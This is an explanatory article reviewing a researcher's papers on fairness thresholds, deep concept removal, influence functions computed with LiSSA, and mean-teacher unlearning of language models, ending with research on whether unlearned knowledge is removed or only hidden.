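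The proof works because the accuracy lost and the change in the gap are both sums over the flipped decisions. Choosing which decisions to flip is therefore a linear program, which minimizes one sum while keeping others within limits. With a single gap, the solution is to start with the flips that reduce the gap most per unit of accuracy lost.

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so a trained model estimates them, including the probability that a person belongs to each group. The method uses a validation set, a separate sample with known outcomes and groups, to choose the thresholds. New decisions don't require data on a person's group, unlike in a well-known 2016 method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, which sets a different threshold for each group.

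The paper also bounds the effect of estimation errors. Let ε be the average error in the estimated probabilities and N the size of the validation set. If ε is small enough and N large enough, then with high probability the accuracy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times √ε + √(log N/N). The gap exceeds its limit by at most a constant times √(log N/N). The second bound does not include ε because the gap is measured directly on the validation set.

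This guarantee needs further assumptions, including that no decision is arbitrarily close to 50/50, which is awkward for a method that preferentially flips borderline decisions. The theorem also takes ε as given. Klochkov's earlier work could in principle help bound ε, but the paper merely cites his 2021 stability result with Zhivotovskiy among work on how training affects such errors.

The main experiments use CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "Attractive" and "Big Nose". The table gives test accuracy and the equalized-odds gap between men and women, both as percentages averaged over three runs.

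| Method | "Big Nose": accuracy | "Big Nose": gap | "Attractive": accuracy | "Attractive": gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness limit | 84.1 | 44.9 | 81.9 | 23.8 |
| Bias scores, limit 10% | 83.5 | 8.4 | 80.9 | 6.7 |
| Bias scores, limit 5% | 83.3 | 4.3 | 80.1 | 2.2 |
| Bias scores, limit 1% | 83.2 | 1.7 | 79.3 | 4.0 |
| Hardt's 2016 method | 78.2 | 0.5 | 71.7 | 3.8 |

For "Big Nose", the most favorable of the six CelebA tasks, the gap almost disappeared while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. For "Attractive", the strictest limit, 1%, was met on the validation set but produced a larger gap on the test photographs than the 5% limit did. Equalized odds also treats the labels as the truth, so no threshold can remove any bias in the annotators' idea of who is attractive.

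The results were weaker on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending with only 5,278 records. Accuracy dropped sharply as the limit tightened, and the gaps on test data often exceeded their targets. Chen, Klochkov and Liu attribute this to having too little data to estimate the probabilities reliably.

The method handles only yes-or-no decisions, and the search can be slow. For equalized odds on CelebA, the search covers every line through two of 5,000 sampled points, or about 12.5 million candidate rules. A faster version in the paper tries only a fixed set of directions.

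### Deep Concept Removal

Bias scoring modifies a trained network's decisions without changing the network itself. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) instead change what the network learns. Klochkov is the first author, and as of August 2024 dblp listed the paper only as a preprint.

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. If a simple classifier can predict a person's gender from those numbers, the network has encoded gender and may use it for an unrelated task. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains a classifier to predict the unwanted concept from the representation while training the network to perform its own task and make that classifier fail.

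This normally requires training images with labels for the concept. Klochkov and colleagues use a separate concept dataset instead, an idea that they take from work by Been Kim and colleagues on interpreting networks. To define "stripes", for example, one collects some pictures with stripes and some without. At a chosen layer, logistic regression then finds a vector v, with one weight for each number in the representation, that best separates the two sets. If v is zero, the classifier ignores the representation and can only guess. The network therefore learns to minimize

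task loss + γ(‖v₁‖² + … + ‖vₘ‖²),

where v₁ to vₘ are the vectors at m chosen layers, ‖v‖² is the sum of a vector's squared weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

An easy loophole would be to multiply all the network's outputs by ten, so that much smaller weights have the same effect. A normalization step prevents this by fixing the scale of the outputs.

Training also requires knowing how v changes when the network changes. Logistic regression has no formula for v, but the researchers add a small penalty on the size of v, which makes the regression loss strongly convex. The solution is then unique, and they can differentiate it implicitly. The calculation uses the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Some layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, have outputs with about 800,000 dimensions, so the Hessian would have 640 billion entries. The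 researchers avoid building it by using an algebraic identity that needs only a much smaller matrix, with one row for each example in the batch.

All of this is standard statistics, but there is no theorem about the result. The paper calls the choice of penalty "purely heuristic" and supports it with experiments. A short v also concerns only linear classifiers, and a more complex classifier might still detect the concept.

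In the main test, the researchers added stripes to images of handwritten digits, at an angle that depended on the digit. A network trained on these images could learn to read the stripes instead of the digits, and would then fail on digits without stripes. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the layer before the output, two networks still scored about 97% to 98% on ordinary digits, but a third dropped to 84%. The third network's last convolutional layer shrinks the representation from about 14,000 numbers to 3,000, which the researchers suspect mixes the stripes with useful information. Adding the penalty at the widest layer brought the accuracy back to about 98%.

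They therefore recommend applying the penalty to most layers just before such a contraction. Tests on a 14-layer network broadly support the rule, with accuracy ranging from below 50% to above 90% depending on the layers chosen. (The paper seems to have swapped the headings of its training and test accuracy columns.) The method also worked when the concept dataset consisted of letters with and without stripes, although accuracy was about three percentage points lower. The network never saw a plain digit in training.

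In another experiment, closer to the paper's motivation, the researchers trained a network to distinguish photographs of 1,255 British professors from those of 1,357 primary school teachers. After ordinary training, a linear classifier could easily predict gender from the network. After concept removal, it predicted gender no better than chance at the last layer, but could still predict age and whether the person wore eyeglasses almost as well as before.

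Concept removal had mixed results on standard benchmarks. The researchers measured accuracy on the group that the network classified least accurately, such as blond men in a test of recognizing blond hair. On CelebA, concept removal raised this accuracy to 83.9%, from 79.7% for a network trained by empirical risk minimization. On Waterbirds, where a network must tell water birds from land birds whatever the background, it fell from 85.5% to 68.2%. The researchers suggest that low-level features such as backgrounds are harder to remove than high-level ones such as gender. This is a guess made after the fact, and the drop is large enough to warrant testing the method on any new task before using it.

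The researchers also say that training is slow and that the method doesn't scale well to bigger models. They left language models for future work.

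## Tracing and removing the effect of training data

Klochkov's two latest known papers are about how particular training data affect a model. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), Klochkov and Yang Liu, an earlier co-author now at the University of California, Santa Cruz, study how to estimate which training examples influenced a model's answer. Klochkov wrote *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (April 2025) alone, and it is about making a model forget chosen text.

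Both problems involve multiplying a gradient by the inverse of a Hessian. A gradient lists how fast a function such as the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss. In Deep Concept Removal, the Hessian covered only the parameters of a small classifier attached to one layer, but here it covers every parameter in the network.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Retraining the model without the example would measure its effect directly, but doing this for each of millions of examples would take too much compute. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the idea from robust statistics to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

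Let ℓ be the loss on a training example and f the log probability that the model gives to some answer. The influence of the example on the answer is

−(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how the example pushes on the parameters. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the push into a movement of the parameters. The same push moves them far in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only slightly where it curves steeply. Multiplying by ∇f then converts the movement into a change in the answer's log probability. A positive result means that giving the example more weight makes the answer more likely.

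The formula works well in simple cases. Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to 100 data points by minimizing the average of ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, and H is 1. For a data point 5 above the mean, ∇ℓ is −5, so −H⁻¹∇ℓ is 5. Removing the point takes away 1/100 of the weight, so the predicted change in θ is −1/100 × 5 = −0.05. The true change is −5/99, or about −0.0505.

H is difficult to store and invert for a large network. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which would need about 200 exabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang already considered this too much computation for networks with millions of parameters.

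H may also have no useful inverse. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions. If one is zero, the inverse doesn't exist. In real networks some are negative, which means training did not end at a minimum. Following a 2022 proposal by Juhan Bae and colleagues, Klochkov and Liu replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative, and add a positive number λ, called damping, to each eigenvalue. They then need to find u = (H + λ)⁻¹g for a gradient g.

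With the remedy, the result approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model with a little extra weight on the example, instead of the effect of retraining without it. During the adjustment, penalties keep the model's predictions and parameters close to where they were. Klochkov and Liu use this "proximal Bregman" objective as their ground truth because it depends less on chance than full retraining does.

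### The iteration and its three settings

Roger Grosse and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), distinguish two ways to approximate u. Parametric methods assume a simpler structure for H. Iterative methods improve a guess step by step using only products of H with vectors, so they don't have to compute H itself. Klochkov and Liu compute each product by shifting the parameters slightly along the vector, then slightly in the opposite direction, and comparing the network's outputs. This takes three forward passes and one backward pass.

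They study an iterative method called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). Up to scaling, each step replaces the current guess u with

u − η[(H̃ + λ)u − g],

where η is the step size and H̃ is an estimate of H from a random batch of data. If u is already correct, the bracket is zero on average and the guess stays put, apart from noise.

Take a model with one parameter, where H = 9, λ = 1 and g = 20. The right answer is 20/10 = 2. If every step uses the true H, the guesses starting from 0 are:

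- With η = 0.05: 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. The error halves each time.
- With η = 0.25: 5, −2.5, 8.75 and so on. Each guess overshoots by more than the last.

With η = 0.1, the first step gives exactly 2. If one training example in five has a curvature of 45 and the others have none, the average curvature is still 9. But if each step uses a single example, the next guess from 2 is 3.8 four times out of five and −5.2 one time in five. The average guess is still 2, but the mean squared error more than triples with every further step. Batches of four examples keep the error bounded, and larger batches reduce it.

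Klochkov and Liu's main theoretical point is that this can happen in general. They construct a classification problem in which LiSSA converges on average while its expected squared error grows without limit. Koh and Liang's version allowed batches of just one example, and later critics found the method unreliable and its settings expensive to tune. Klochkov and Liu show how to calculate all three settings from the largest eigenvalue of H, written λₘₐₓ, and its trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues:

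- The step size should be about 1/(λₘₐₓ + λ).
- The batch size should be at least C × trace/λₘₐₓ, where C is a constant somewhat above 1. They use 2.
- The number of steps should be proportional to (λₘₐₓ + λ)/λ.

The batch rule depends on a condition about how much the curvature varies between batches. They derive the condition under simplifying assumptions, such as that the gradients of different tokens in a text are mostly unrelated, and a rough numerical check on three networks supports it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

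They estimate the trace by averaging gᵀHg, a quadratic form of the kind the Hanson-Wright inequality covers, over random vectors g. To estimate λₘₐₓ, they use random projections to compress H into a matrix small enough to analyze. The table shows their recommendations for λ = 5.

| Model | Parameters | λₘₐₓ | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
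| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The requirement is easy to meet for the language models because a single passage of text usually has more than 200 tokens. Klochkov and Liu released their code as gnhtools, which they say can run LiSSA for a 7-billion-parameter model on one machine with four A100 processors.

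The batch size for ResNet-50 looks like a mistake. The paper's own formula and estimates give nearly 90 images, not 5.

This matters for the main experiment, which used the recommended settings. Klochkov and Liu took 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and compared LiSSA's influences with the proximal Bregman ground truth on both ResNets. For some training images the two agreed closely. For others, both were too close to zero to compare. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, which they attribute to the adjusted model moving too far for the approximation to hold. They do not say how many images fell into each group. For one image on ResNet-50, LiSSA produced numbers too large for the computer to store. They blame an unusually large gradient, but if they used batches of 5, the small batch size could also be the cause.

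A second experiment tested the batch rule on ResNet-18. LiSSA's estimates settled faster with batches of 100 or 200 than with batches of 10, even when ten of the small-batch runs were averaged. This is good evidence that batch size matters. No estimates for language models were compared with the ground truth.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

Many researchers working with language models skip the Hessian and measure only how similar two examples' gradients are. Klochkov and Liu examine what this leaves out. Apart from an overall scale, multiplying a gradient by (H + λ)⁻¹ scales its component in each direction by λ/(λⱼ + λ), where λⱼ is the curvature in that direction. With λ = 5, the component in a direction with curvature 780 shrinks to 0.6% of its original size, while one in a direction with curvature 0.5 keeps 91%.

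They guess that the high-curvature directions represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, and that the rest carry more specific content. To test this, they had Claude 3 Opus write ten sentences about historical or scientific facts, on subjects such as the Mona Lisa and the moon landing, with a paraphrase of each. On OPT, using the Hessian generally made unrelated sentences look less alike, so the paraphrases stood out more. The result fits their guess, though ten facts and one model are limited evidence.

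They compare the effect to TF-IDF, an old search-engine formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones. For a very simple language model that ignores word order, they show that the influence function is approximately a version of TF-IDF.

Damping limits this reweighting. The trace of OPT's Hessian is about 12,000, so at most 2,400 or so of its 1.3 billion directions can have a curvature above 5. The calculation shrinks those few directions and leaves nearly all the others almost unchanged. A smaller λ would let more of the Hessian affect the result, but would require more steps. Klochkov and Liu say that LiSSA is feasible for large models if the damping is large enough, and recommend it mainly as a baseline for checking methods that need less computation.

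### Whether influence estimates are reliable

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) still describes these products as difficult to compute efficiently. Its algorithm, ASTRA, combines a parametric approximation of the Hessian with an iteration similar to LiSSA, using the approximation to guide the iteration.

Even with a more accurate calculation, the examples ranked as influential might not be the ones that taught the model something. Results from studies of language models vary, as *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) notes. The most direct test is *Under the Influence* (2026), by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without any example of a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. If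 only the model trained on all the data learns the property, the removed examples must have taught it, and a good influence method should rank them highly.

The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The test compared three methods, one that ignores the Hessian and two that approximate it. It did not include LiSSA.

Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier, less encouraging results on facts. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, an influence method was worse at finding text that states a fact than BM25, a keyword search formula descended from TF-IDF. If the inverse Hessian helps mainly by discounting what is common, as Klochkov and Liu suggest, BM25 is a strong alternative because it does this directly. But finding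 text that states a fact is a different task from finding the text the model learned it from, so this result doesn't prove that the influence scores were wrong.

Redundant data cause another problem. If a sentence appears in the training data a hundred times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might change a lot. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this among the limitations of influence functions. To validate their method, the researchers trained 270 small models with different groups of data removed, but they caution that this doesn't show that the scores predict how large the effect of removal will be.

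### The mean teacher algorithm

With an exact influence function, one could unlearn an example simply by calculating how it moved the parameters and moving them back. The redundancy problem is one reason this is hard for a language model, since the text to remove may be a whole collection of books or articles.

The simplest alternative is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model becomes worse at predicting it. But the model uses many of the same parameters to predict other text, so its general abilities decline too. Klochkov's 2025 paper is about the trade-off between reducing memorization and keeping the model useful.

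The paper applies the mean teacher algorithm, which Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola introduced in 2017 for a different purpose. It uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student is trained to forget the text, with a penalty if its predictions differ from the teacher's. The teacher slowly follows the student, typically by moving its parameters a small fraction of the way toward the student's after each step. The student therefore stays close to the teacher, but over many steps both can move far from the original model.

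Klochkov shows that the algorithm can approximate slow natural gradient descent. A sketch explains why. Let U be the unlearning loss, which falls as the model forgets. For small changes, the penalty for differing from the teacher is approximately ½dᵀFd, where d is the difference in parameters and F is the Fisher information matrix. If s sets how weak the penalty is, the student minimizes

U + (1/(2s)) dᵀFd,

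and the solution is roughly d = −sF⁻¹∇U. The teacher then takes a small part of this step. Ordinary gradient descent moves along −∇U, while natural gradient descent moves along −F⁻¹∇U.

For a language model, F is the same matrix as the Gauss-Newton Hessian in the 2024 paper, so F⁻¹∇U is also an inverse Hessian-vector product. Here, ordinary training approximates this product without LiSSA.

Dividing by the curvature protects the rest of the model. Suppose that moving in either of two directions reduces memorization equally fast, but the curvature is 100 in the first and 1 in the second. Ordinary gradient descent moves equally far in both, while natural gradient descent moves 100 times farther in the second than in the first. For the same amount of forgetting, natural gradient descent disturbs the model's other predictions about 25 times less. Klochkov writes that the method "inherently seeks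 low-curvature updates that are less likely to degrade the model utility". Because he is the sole author, this is the best evidence of how he sees unlearning. He treats it as a matter of limiting side effects and doesn't guarantee that the method will avoid them.

The gradients in slow natural gradient descent can vanish, for example when the model has memorized the text it should unlearn. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the next token of that text. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, whose gradient with respect to the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − p. If p is 0.999, the gradient is only 0.001, so unlearning hardly starts on the memorized text, where it is most needed.

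Klochkov's solution is a new loss he calls "negative log-unlikelihood" (NLUL). Read literally, the name means −log(1 − p), where 1 − p is the probability of producing any other token. The gradient of this loss is p, so it is 0.999 for the memorized token. The gradient shrinks to zero as p does, so the loss stops changing the model once the token has been forgotten. Gradient ascent instead has its largest gradients on tokens that already have a low probability, which helps explain why it can wreck a model.

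Klochkov tested the combination on MUSE, a 2024 benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues that uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its six criteria are whether the model still recites the text to be forgotten, whether it still knows the content, whether an outsider can tell the text was in the training data, how well the model performs otherwise, and how well the method handles large removals and repeated requests. Klochkov claims an improvement only on "some metrics". This is a modest result, because a method can easily score better on forgetting by doing more damage to the model's other abilities, or better on usefulness by forgetting less.

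### Removed or only hidden

A model could score perfectly on a test of forgetting and might still retain the information. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports on hundreds of small experiments, run over eight months, with many kinds of unlearning. Almost all the methods made the model bad at predicting the unwanted text, but a little further training on that material usually restored its accuracy almost immediately. The report concludes that the capabilities were "merely hidden".

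*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 2. After unlearning with gradient ascent or either of two other common methods, the model quickly relearned what it had supposedly forgotten. A model treated with DareU, the paper's own method, resisted relearning better, but not as well as one retrained without the data.

Further training might put the information back instead of uncovering it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by changing only the prompt, not the unlearned model. Adding phrases that emphasized key words from the missing knowledge recovered some of it, about twice as much as randomly sampling the model's answers did. The unchanged model must therefore still have contained at least part of that knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures more broadly that existing unlearning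 methods suppress information in a model's outputs but leave it in the internal representations.

The mean teacher algorithm may well have the same weakness. It starts from the model that memorized the text and favors changes that disturb the model's predictions as little as possible. This helps keep the model useful, but it gives no reason to expect every trace of the text to disappear. MUSE can't show whether it does, because it doesn't test whether a model relearns the text quickly.

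Whether hiding information in a model is enough depends on the purpose. It may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop reciting a novel and keeps the model on its own servers. It is not enough for dangerous knowledge in a model that anyone can download, because users can bring the knowledge back by training the model further.
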